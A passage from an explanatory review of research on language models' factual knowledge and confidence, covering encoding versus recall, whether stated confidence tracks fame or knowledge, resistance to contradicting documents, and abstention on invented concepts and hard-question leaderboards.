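These correlations cannot isolate the effect of frequency. A frequent fact is also likely to appear early in training, recur late and come in many wordings, and some types of fact are both common and easy to guess. To separate these effects, researchers have to decide how often each fact appears, and in what form, before they train the model.

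### Facts that models store but cannot recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, set out to separate errors about facts a model never stored from errors about facts it stored but cannot retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and tested 13 models. They illustrate the idea with the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

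Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model receives the text that leads up to the answer in the Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished last sentence. The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are right. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes on either question.

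Four more questions test knowledge, without the passage. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, in different words, and two ask in reverse which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model knows the fact only if it passes all four. Calderon and colleagues ran these tests with and without thinking, meaning text that a model generates to work through a question before it answers. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions. The results place each fact in one of five groups:

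| Group | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Larger models mainly improved at encoding. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

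Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A hypothetical model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, which is close to the real figures. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap. On the two forward questions alone, which run in the same direction as the original text, GPT-5 without thinking still recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

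Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Least viewed | Most viewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

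The rare facts in this test are not very rare, because each comes from a Wikipedia article and developers probably train their models on Wikipedia. Even the best models fail most of Li's hardest questions, which suggests that models have not stored many rarer facts. Calderon and colleagues also used page views, which measure popularity rather than exposure in training.

When asked a question in reverse, the models could often recognise an answer that they failed to produce, which is further evidence that models store more than they can recall. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts when asked in reverse, about nine percentage points less than when asked forwards. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine of them.

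In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts the model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not encoded. If thinking worked mainly by reasoning out the answer or by giving the model more varied guesses, it should have helped more with facts the model had not stored. The answers also became more consistent, which counts against varied guessing. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) likewise found that thinking helps models answer simple factual questions whose answers they otherwise almost never reach. They also found that when a model makes up facts while it thinks, its final answer is more likely to be false.

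### Exposure, storage and recall as separate targets

A signal inside a model could therefore track exposure or storage accurately but predict recall poorly. If Gemini 3 Pro had a signal that tracked storage perfectly, it would be positive for 94.5% of the rare facts in the table, but without thinking the model would fail to recall more than a third of those. A signal that tracked only popularity would instead be low for all of the rare facts, including the roughly 60% that the model can recall directly.

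Exposure and storage are fixed once training ends, whereas recall depends on how the question is worded and how long the model has to think. A model may recall a stored fact when asked where Oasis first played but not when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. The leading models could recall 10–20% of the facts only if they thought first. A signal meant to predict recall therefore has to change with the wording and the thinking time. A signal that stays the same when these change is more likely to follow exposure or storage.

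This makes confidence harder to score. A model that was confident about the reverse question on Oasis might pick the right band from a list of four but name the wrong one without the list, as a person with a feeling of knowing might. An experimenter who graded only the open answer would call the model overconfident, even if its confidence had accurately reflected whether it had stored the fact.

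## Whether stated confidence follows fame or knowledge

A model's confidence can follow its exposure to something only if the model retains some estimate of that exposure. Merullo and colleagues recovered a rough estimate from models' internal representations, but a model might hold this information without being able to report it.

### Asking models how well known something is

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two OLMo models to judge the popularity of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They compared these judgments with each entity's exposure, counted across all 7.4 trillion tokens of the models' training text. The models scored each entity from 0 to 1,000 in one version of the task and picked the more popular of two entities in the other. A standard statistical method turned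 these choices into a ranking.

The table shows how well each ranking matched entity exposure. The figures are rank correlations averaged over the five entity types, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Ranking | All entities | Rarest half | Most frequent half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
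| 32-billion-parameter model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32-billion-parameter model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The overall correlations are high partly because of how the researchers chose the entities. From 5,000 candidates of each type, they kept only the 200 with the lowest exposure and the 200 with the highest. A model that separated these two groups but ordered the entities within each at random would still reach a correlation of 0.75. (On a scale from 0 to 1, evenly spaced ranks have a variance of 1/12, and the averages of the two halves, 1/4 and 3/4, have a variance of 1/16. The ratio of 1/16 to 1/12 is 0.75.) The larger model's 0.795 therefore shows mainly that it can tell very famous entities from very obscure ones.

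The correlation of 0.31 among the rarest entities is better evidence that the model retains a graded estimate of exposure, because the extremes cannot inflate it. The estimate is rough, and its accuracy varies by type of entity. The correlation was 0.48 for products but only 0.14 for people. The estimate is still more accurate than page views, which hardly track exposure among rare entities. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments are closer to exposure than to page views. However, they report only how well the judgments and page views each match exposure, not how well the judgments match page views.

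Judging how well known something is also differs from judging whether one can answer a question about it. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' difficulty estimates barely predicted which questions the models themselves got wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.55 for most of them. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) separates the two judgments with two prompts. One asks what percentage of college-educated people would get a question right, and the other asks how confident the model is that it would get the question right itself. If the second estimate predicts a model's behaviour no better than the first, its stated confidence may reflect only how hard the question is for people in general.

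### Confidence about famous and obscure entities

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared the effects of fame and knowledge on stated confidence. The experiment used 200 questions from PopQA, half about the entities with the most page views and half about those with the fewest. Eight models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. (Two of the eight were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that think before answering, tested alongside the ordinary versions.)

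Across all the questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.305 with page views. This came entirely from the difference between famous entities, where models tended to give a 5, and obscure ones, where they tended to give a 3. Among the obscure entities, the correlation was −0.005. Whether the model had answered the same question correctly beforehand did predict its confidence about these entities, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. A model's general level of confidence seems to depend on the entity's fame, with a slight adjustment for whether the model knows the particular fact.

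The models' confidence could have followed exposure among the obscure entities despite its −0.005 correlation with page views. These entities all had few page views, and Mozafari and colleagues found that page views are a poor measure of exposure among rare entities. Exposure to the fact might even explain the 0.134 correlation between confidence and correctness, since it would make a model both more likely to answer correctly and more confident. Testing this would require repeating the experiment on a model with a searchable corpus.

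The models also differed from one another:

| Model | Correlation of confidence with page views | Correlation of confidence with earlier correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.234 | 0.132 |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that Claude's confidence reflects fame and knowledge equally, while the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama reflects fame more than knowledge. But the correlations behind this conclusion cover famous and obscure questions together, so confidence that followed fame alone would still correlate with correctness. The two columns also show different kinds of correlation, so small differences between them mean little.

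The confidence ratings are also hard to interpret because every question came with a document that contradicted the right answer. The models wrote out their reasoning, rated their confidence and then gave a final answer, so a rating could refer to the model's memory, the document or the answer it was about to give. In one of the three conditions, the models were told to answer only from the document, so a high rating there meant confidence in the document.

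For example, Claude was asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965, and shown a false document that called him a politician. It accepted this claim in one condition, suggesting that there might be another Tsutomu Seki, and rejected it in another. Both times, it listed the same facts about the astronomer and rated its confidence at 4. The scale was also too coarse for some models. Gemini gave the top rating in 91% of its responses. The correlation of 0.134 may therefore understate how much models' stated confidence can reflect what they know.

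### Better results on ordinary trivia

Stated confidence looks far more informative in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026). They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions, with no contradicting documents, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence together. The AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude.

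Those scores depend on very few mistakes. After the researchers corrected marking errors and dropped one disputed question, about the origin of French fries, DeepSeek had 9 wrong answers out of 99 and Claude had 8. Each of DeepSeek's wrong answers therefore determines a ninth of its AUROC. If DeepSeek had made one more mistake and given it higher confidence than every right answer, its score would have dropped from 0.956 to about 0.86.

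The questions were also easy for these models, which got 91–92% of them right. As Park and colleagues warn, a model that states the same confidence for every answer can appear to have self-knowledge on an easy test, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

Fame could still produce a high AUROC if the wrong answers came mostly from obscure questions. Suppose a model gave low confidence to 12 questions that looked obscure, 8 of which it got wrong, and high confidence to the other 87, of which it got only 1 wrong. Its AUROC would be 0.92, even though its confidence would not vary within either group, as with the invented model that separated only famous people from obscure ones. Fame alone would have to identify the errors almost perfectly, which seems unlikely. But Meyer and colleagues did not measure how well known the subjects of their questions were, so their results do not rule out a large contribution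 from fame.

DeepSeek also wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated its confidence in each claim. Its confidence averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted. The AUROC for separating the two groups by confidence was 0.884, but Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and DeepSeek gave one of those at least 90% confidence.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, compared token-probability confidence with a more direct measure of knowledge. They asked each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same questions 32 times, and called a fact "highly known" if at least 85% of the answers were right. They measured confidence separately, as the probability the model gave to its most likely answer. When confidence was 0.90 or more, the fact was highly known in over 88% of cases, rising to over 95% when confidence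 was 0.95 or more.

The two measures are less independent than they seem, because both depend on the probabilities the model gives to its answers. A model that gives one answer a probability above 0.90 will nearly always repeat it, whether or not it is right. In the experiment, these stable answers were also usually correct. But even on the easy questions in the TriviaQA experiment, DeepSeek repeated its wrong answer in all three further attempts for four of its nine errors.

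Difficulty explains some of the contrast between the trivia results and those on obscure entities, at least for the level of confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on a range of tasks and found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and usually underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence falls less than accuracy as questions become harder.

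Michael and colleagues asked models to predict how long a person would live, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also had to state the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The researchers calculated the real probability from official life tables. For guesses within one year, average stated confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence changed less than the real probability did, even though the question made its difficulty obvious. Overconfidence about obscure entities therefore need not come from failing to recognize that they are obscure.

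The hard-easy effect does not explain why the experiments on trivia and on obscure entities differed in how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The experiments also differed in the models, the confidence scale, the presence of a false document and the fame of the subjects, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The trivia results show that stated confidence can be highly informative on a mixed set of questions, but not how informative it would be among questions about equally famous subjects.

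### Stated confidence and token probabilities

An early comparison of stated and token-probability confidence also seemed to show that models judge their knowledge better when the questions are obscure. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-3.5 on facts about celebrities and their parents. The Parent questions ask who a celebrity's mother or father is. The Child questions name the parent, who is usually much less famous, and ask for a child of that parent.

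The models answered each question and said whether they were certain or uncertain. To compare this with the token probabilities, the researchers used a fifth of the questions to choose a cutoff and counted a model as confident when its answer's probability was above it. For each type of confidence, they then measured how often the model was either confident and right or unconfident and wrong. The results for ChatGPT are below, with an added row for a model that gives the same reply every time.

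| | Parent questions | Child questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 57.8% | 13.2% |
| Match for stated confidence | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| Match for token-probability confidence | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| Match for a constant reply | 57.8% (always "certain") | 86.8% (always "uncertain") |

Ni and colleagues concluded that models judge their knowledge better on less common questions, because both types of confidence matched the outcome more often on the Child questions. Comparing each type with the constant reply suggests the opposite. Token-probability confidence beat the constant reply by 19 points on the Parent questions but by only about 1 on the Child questions. Stated confidence was 4 points better than the constant reply on the Parent questions and 19 points worse on the Child questions. The other version of GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. These models' confidence was informative on questions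 about celebrities, but on questions about the celebrities' parents it added almost nothing to the fact that most answers were wrong.

Each pair of questions concerns the same two people, so the number of documents that mention both is the same in either direction. That number therefore cannot explain why ChatGPT said it was certain on 77% of the Parent questions but only 44% of the Child questions. The drop could come from the fame of the person named in the question or from the model's greater difficulty in recalling the fact when asked the Child question, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

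Stated and token-probability confidence often disagreed about individual answers. Across the four models and three question sets, the correlation between them was only 0.13 to 0.38. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered and blocked parts of models' internal activity to see where stated confidence comes from. They found that a model computes it around the time it produces the answer, stores it just after the answer, and retrieves it when the user asks for a rating. The stored information explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that the token probabilities did not, which suggests that stated confidence is not simply a copy of them.

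Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra information as an evaluation of the answer's quality. That information could include knowledge of the fact, cues such as how well known the subject is, or both. A better prediction of the rating does not show which of these the model relies on.

### Confidence in a wrong but familiar answer

Most of these comparisons concern the fame of the entity in the question, but the answer may matter more. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed particular films, who performed particular songs and where basketball players were born. The researchers could not search the models' training data, so they estimated an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it, and the association between two entities by how many Wikipedia articles mention both.

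Among wrong answers about films, token-probability confidence was higher when the film was more strongly associated with the director the model named. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 across the six models, after the researchers controlled for the popularity of both the film and the director. Confidence was almost unrelated to the film's popularity, with correlations of about 0.05. Songs showed a similar pattern. Basketball did not, probably because very few articles mention both a player and the city the model named.

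A film's fame did not by itself make a model much more confident about who directed it, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that confidence follows fame. But this result does not show that confidence follows knowledge. For example, a model may be highly confident in wrongly naming a film's producer as its director because it has seen the two names together many times.

Ni and colleagues also argue that models' wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones. This was clearest for birthplaces, where ChatGPT repeatedly named a small set of well-known cities. The median wrong city had pages in 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the correct city. The pattern reversed for films, where the median wrong director had pages in 5 editions and the correct one in 21.

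When the researchers trained a small network to predict correctness, adding a count of joint mentions to token-probability confidence raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877, which suggests the confidence scores did not already capture everything useful about association. When the models estimated the entities' popularity and association themselves, the adjusted confidence matched the outcome 79.0% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the original confidence and 83.7% when the researchers used Wikipedia data. The models' estimates thus seem to contain some information about popularity that their confidence leaves out, but less than an outside count provides. These are correlations based on proxies, so they do not show that exposure itself caused the confidence.

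### Changes in confidence when exposure stays the same

Some influences on a model's confidence have nothing to do with how often a fact appeared in its training data. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They presented the answer sometimes as the model's own response and sometimes as part of the user's message.

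On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The average increase was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a choice among phrases from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points. Since the question and answer were identical in both versions, a difference in exposure to the fact cannot explain the increase.

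The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own response, including options it would not have chosen. The higher confidence therefore comes from where the answer appears in the conversation (and, for some prompts, from asking about "your answer" instead of "the answer"), not from any memory of how the model reached it. Only one option can be right, so confidence in the four options for a question should add up to 100%. Averaged over the models, it added up to 198–315% when the options appeared as the model's responses and 135–243% when they came from the user.

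Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared each model with its base version, which had only been pretrained. Using the probabilities of the answer letters, they found that later training raised the average calibration error by 13 percentage points, and that the chat format added nearly 3 more. The later training changed how the models express confidence far more than their accuracy, which rose by less than 4 points. A chat model's confidence may therefore be a poor match for its exposure to facts even if the base model's probabilities reflected that exposure well.

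The wording of the request also affects stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept the trivia answers fixed and asked for confidence again in two equivalent ways, one of which asked for the probability of being wrong. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold, so an application that showed users only high-confidence answers would have shown or hidden them depending on the wording.

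Models may also learn stock ways of sounding confident. To look for this, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the public training data of several models for passages that resembled the question and answer and passages that resembled the request for a confidence rating. They estimated each passage's influence on the model's response by comparing how training on the passage would change the model with how training on the response would change it. They reported a ratio that is above 1 when the passages about the question usually had more influence. It was 1.42 for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 but 0.78 for the 13-billion-parameter version, for which generic passages about confidence more often had the greater influence.

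Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Their measure only weakly supports this. When they removed the confidence rating from the response and repeated the calculation, the ratios hardly changed, at 1.41 and 0.75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the ratios have little to do with why a model gave one rating instead of another.

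### Resistance to contradicting documents

A model can also show a sense of knowing without reporting any confidence. If someone gives it a document that contradicts what it learned in training, it can accept the new claim or keep its original answer. Keeping the original answer is a sign that the model is relying on something it learned in training.

The best evidence on exposure comes from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* by Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), who studied the Pythia models, whose training corpus is public. They placed short statements, some true of the question's subject and others irrelevant or false, before questions on 122 topics, and measured how much the statements changed the model's next-word probabilities. They also counted how often the corpus mentions each entity within 50 words of the correct answer. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model,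 the statements tended to change the probabilities less when the entity and answer appeared together more often (a correlation of −0.23).

The correlation is weak because the relationship is mainly an upper limit on the size of the effect, which falls as exposure rises. The statements sometimes had a large effect on rarely mentioned pairs and sometimes almost none, while large effects were rare for frequently mentioned pairs. High exposure thus seems to make a model's answer harder to change, but low exposure does not guarantee that the answer will change.

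Newer models show a similar relationship with page views, but only under some conditions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions. When a false statement appeared before the question, most models accepted it almost every time, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (99.1% of cases) and GPT-5.5 (98.4%). When the model's own answer came first and the false statement followed, those two models' rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

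In that second situation, all five models followed the false statement less often when the entity was better known. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views reduced the odds of following it by 31–40%, depending on the model. The difference was largest for Llama 4 Maverick, which followed the statement on 85% of questions in the least-viewed third and 54% in the most-viewed third.

Resistance may have increased overall partly because the models tend to favour answers that appear as their own, but that would not explain why it also rose with fame. A more likely complication is that the experiment used the model's first answer, whether or not it was right. A model that had guessed or hedged about an obscure entity had less basis for keeping its answer. Resistance could therefore have risen with page views because of fame, knowledge of the fact or both.

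Two further results suggest that knowledge matters more than fame. Among the obscure entities in the experiment on stated confidence, a model's confidence rating predicted whether it would resist the document, while page views did not. Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge directly, by asking each question 32 times, and then changed the correct answer in a supporting passage by varying amounts. One passage gave the year of a census in an Iranian village as 1966 or 2106 instead of 2006. For facts the model knew well, it soon stopped following the passage as the error grew. For facts it had never or rarely answered correctly, it still followed the passage more than 70% of the time, even when the error was extreme. However, the facts it knew well may also have concerned more famous subjects.

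Instructions can affect whether a model shows this sense of knowing. In a further test of the five models, Jeripity Venkata kept the false statement in the prompt but varied which source the models were told to use. When told to rely only on the document, the models followed it nearly every time, but when told to use their own knowledge, they followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A model that repeats a false document may therefore still be able to give the right answer if told to use its own knowledge.

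## How models answer about obscure and invented entities

Even when a model's training text is private, researchers can test how it responds to unfamiliar entities by inventing them. There was never a "Delta Air train crash", so a model should have had no exposure to it or to any fact about it. Google's Gemma 3 confabulated when it replied that the crash was also known as the North Tarrytown train disaster.

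Testing models with invented entities has two weaknesses. First, the right response is always some form of doubt, so a model that doubted everything would get a perfect score unless researchers also asked it about real entities. Second, only the name as a whole is new. The training text contains plenty about Delta Air Lines and about train crashes, and a model may be responding to those parts.

### Inventing 62,000 concepts

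In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 nonexistent concepts out of real ones. About 37,000 are medical, scientific or legal terms, and the rest are entities such as events, creative works and places. None are people. To invent a term, their program replaced half the words of a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", which blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". To invent an entity, the program attached a rarer name to a common phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner".

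They then searched for each candidate in Dolma, a public corpus of more than 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded the 28% that appeared there even once. Two checks on a sample of 2,260 concepts suggest that few real ones remained. A web search flagged 4.6% as existing, and Dolma contained a variant form of 6.9%. Excluding either group hardly changed the results. However, only one of the 23 models they tested, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma. For the others, a concept's absence from Dolma makes it likely, but not certain, that the concept was also absent from their training data.

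The models had to answer questions about whether each concept exists, what it means, when it appeared or happened, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments agreed well with those of four human annotators on 120 responses. For a closer analysis, it also sorted responses into six kinds:

| Response | What the model does |
|---|---|
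| Uncertainty | Admits that it does not know the concept or cannot confirm that it exists |
| Alternative | Suggests that the user means a similarly named real concept |
| Context | Asks for more information |
| Guess from parts | Breaks up the name to work out what it might mean |
| Presumed existence | Withholds the detail but writes as if the concept were real |
| Direct answer | Gives details as if the concept were real |

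Jung and Gonen count the first five as abstention. Counting the fifth is lenient, since a model that describes an invented festival as having no fixed location has not recognised that the festival is invented.

### Doubt that depends on the question

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about every concept. On average, they treated the concept as real in 16% of responses when asked whether it existed, but in 33% when asked what it meant. Across all four questions, the share ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. Other models answered questions about a subset of 1,200 invented entities. The table gives the share of responses that treated the entity as real.

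| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, is the clearest case. It rarely confirmed that an invented entity existed, but it usually gave a location when the question assumed the entity existed. The model may have had information that the name was unfamiliar but not used it when asked for a location. Or it may simply tend to answer "no" when asked whether something exists.

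Questions about meaning are a less reliable test than questions about dates and places, at least for technical terms, because a term's parts can suggest its meaning. Someone who knows that levamisole is a drug and that dermatitis is a skin inflammation can roughly guess what the invented "levamisole dermatitis" would be. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated invented terms as real in 42% of responses about their meaning but only 14% of responses about their date.

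Models also confabulated slightly more about names that looked plausible. The confabulation rate correlated at 0.19 with the probability a language model gave the name, and at 0.21 with the name's similarity to the real concept behind it. These correlations are weak, but exposure to the whole names cannot easily explain them, because the models should never have seen any of those names in training. The correlations fit the idea that a model's willingness to answer depends partly on how familiar a name looks.

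Odd-looking names may also make the test too easy. On average, two human raters scored the invented entities 2.6 out of 5 for specificity and rare real ones 3.6. Models might confabulate more about more convincing fakes, and their internal activity may also differ between invented names and unfamiliar real ones.

### Rare and common real concepts

Jung and Gonen also asked seven of the models and OLMo-7B about real concepts, to check whether they abstained selectively. They called a concept common if it appeared at least 500 times in Dolma and rare if it appeared no more than 15 times. Many of the models abstained much more often on invented concepts than on common ones. But the three that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones, so part of their good performance may come from a general tendency to abstain.

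Models responded to rare concepts much as they did to invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, the abstention rate for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare concepts, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. The mix of abstention types was also similar. On a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no overlap), the median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

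Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented concepts in place of rare ones to test how models handle unfamiliar material. The result also suggests that models' abstention at least roughly follows their exposure to an entity, with a handful of mentions having much the same effect as none. However, a high correlation does not mean the rates were equal, since a model could abstain consistently less often on rare concepts than on invented ones. The comparison also covers only whether models answered, not whether their answers about rare concepts were right, so it cannot show whether they declined questions they could have answered.

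### Hard questions that have answers

With questions that have known answers, researchers can count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude then scored below 50% on it. Some of the reference answers were wrong, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 cleaned questions.

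*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test run by the company Artificial Analysis. The researchers used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case (the answer is Faulkner County). Models answer without searching the web, and the researchers tell them in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

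The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which reduces the usual reward for guessing. Abstentions and partly right answers count as zero. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully right. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a model would get by declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

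Scores have since risen a lot. The figures below come from three Artificial Analysis leaderboards published in 2026: one from early in the year, one from the spring, and one for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the company made harder by removing questions that had become too easy. The leaderboards give some of the percentages, and the rest are calculated using the definitions above.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Last group as a share of all responses not right |
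|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 56% | 40% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 31% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 89% |

The two Gemini 3 models differ by only one percentage point in accuracy, but Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to about nine in ten of the questions it did not get right, compared with about half for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An accuracy ranking does not show this difference. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which has the newest accuracy results, places GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2, but accuracy alone cannot show how often either model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer.

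### Why more abstention is not always better

A high abstention rate can come from a good sense of knowing or from a general habit of declining. In an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from later in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small is unlikely to have a better sense of knowing than GPT-6 Astra, and it more likely declines to answer almost everything.

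Three hypothetical models, each given 100 questions, show why the usual scores cannot separate these cases. If they had to answer every question, the first two would get 60 right and the third would get 80.

| | Selective | Declines at random | Never declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 6 | 80 |
| Wrong | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Declined | 36 | 90 | 0 |
| Net score | 56 | 2 | 60 |
| Abstentions as a share of responses not right | 90% | 96% | 0% |
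| Answerable questions declined | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 90% | 90% | 0% |

The model that declines at random has the highest abstention share, and the one that never declines has the highest net score. Only the selective model's abstentions reflect what it knows. This shows only in the last two rows, where it declines many more of the questions it would get wrong than of those it would get right.

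Leaderboards don't have the data to fill in those two rows for real models, because when a model declines a question, there is no answer to grade. An experimenter could fill them in by asking the model the declined questions again and requiring an answer.

Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a rough estimate of how selectively a model abstains. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained or gave a partly right answer on 19 more than Gemini 3 Pro did. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined a random 19 of the 96 questions it attempted, it would have lost about 11 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 1 fewer right answer and 18 fewer wrong ones. If the models know roughly the same facts, its extra abstentions were highly selective. But Gemini 3.1 Pro may also know more, and the right answers it gained would then hide some that it lost by abstaining. A model could also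 abstain selectively by recognising obscure topics, without having any information about the particular fact.

### Larger models and models that reason

Larger models know more but are not reliably better at abstaining. Among the open models that Jackson and colleagues tested, accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Results were even less regular for invented entities. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of responses that gave a location for an invented entity fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. For Llama, the share was 4% at 8 billion parameters and 36% at 70 billion, although those two models come from different releases and may also differ in training. The increases may occur because larger models have more related text to draw on when a name is unfamiliar, much as Koriat's participants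 felt surer when more came to mind.

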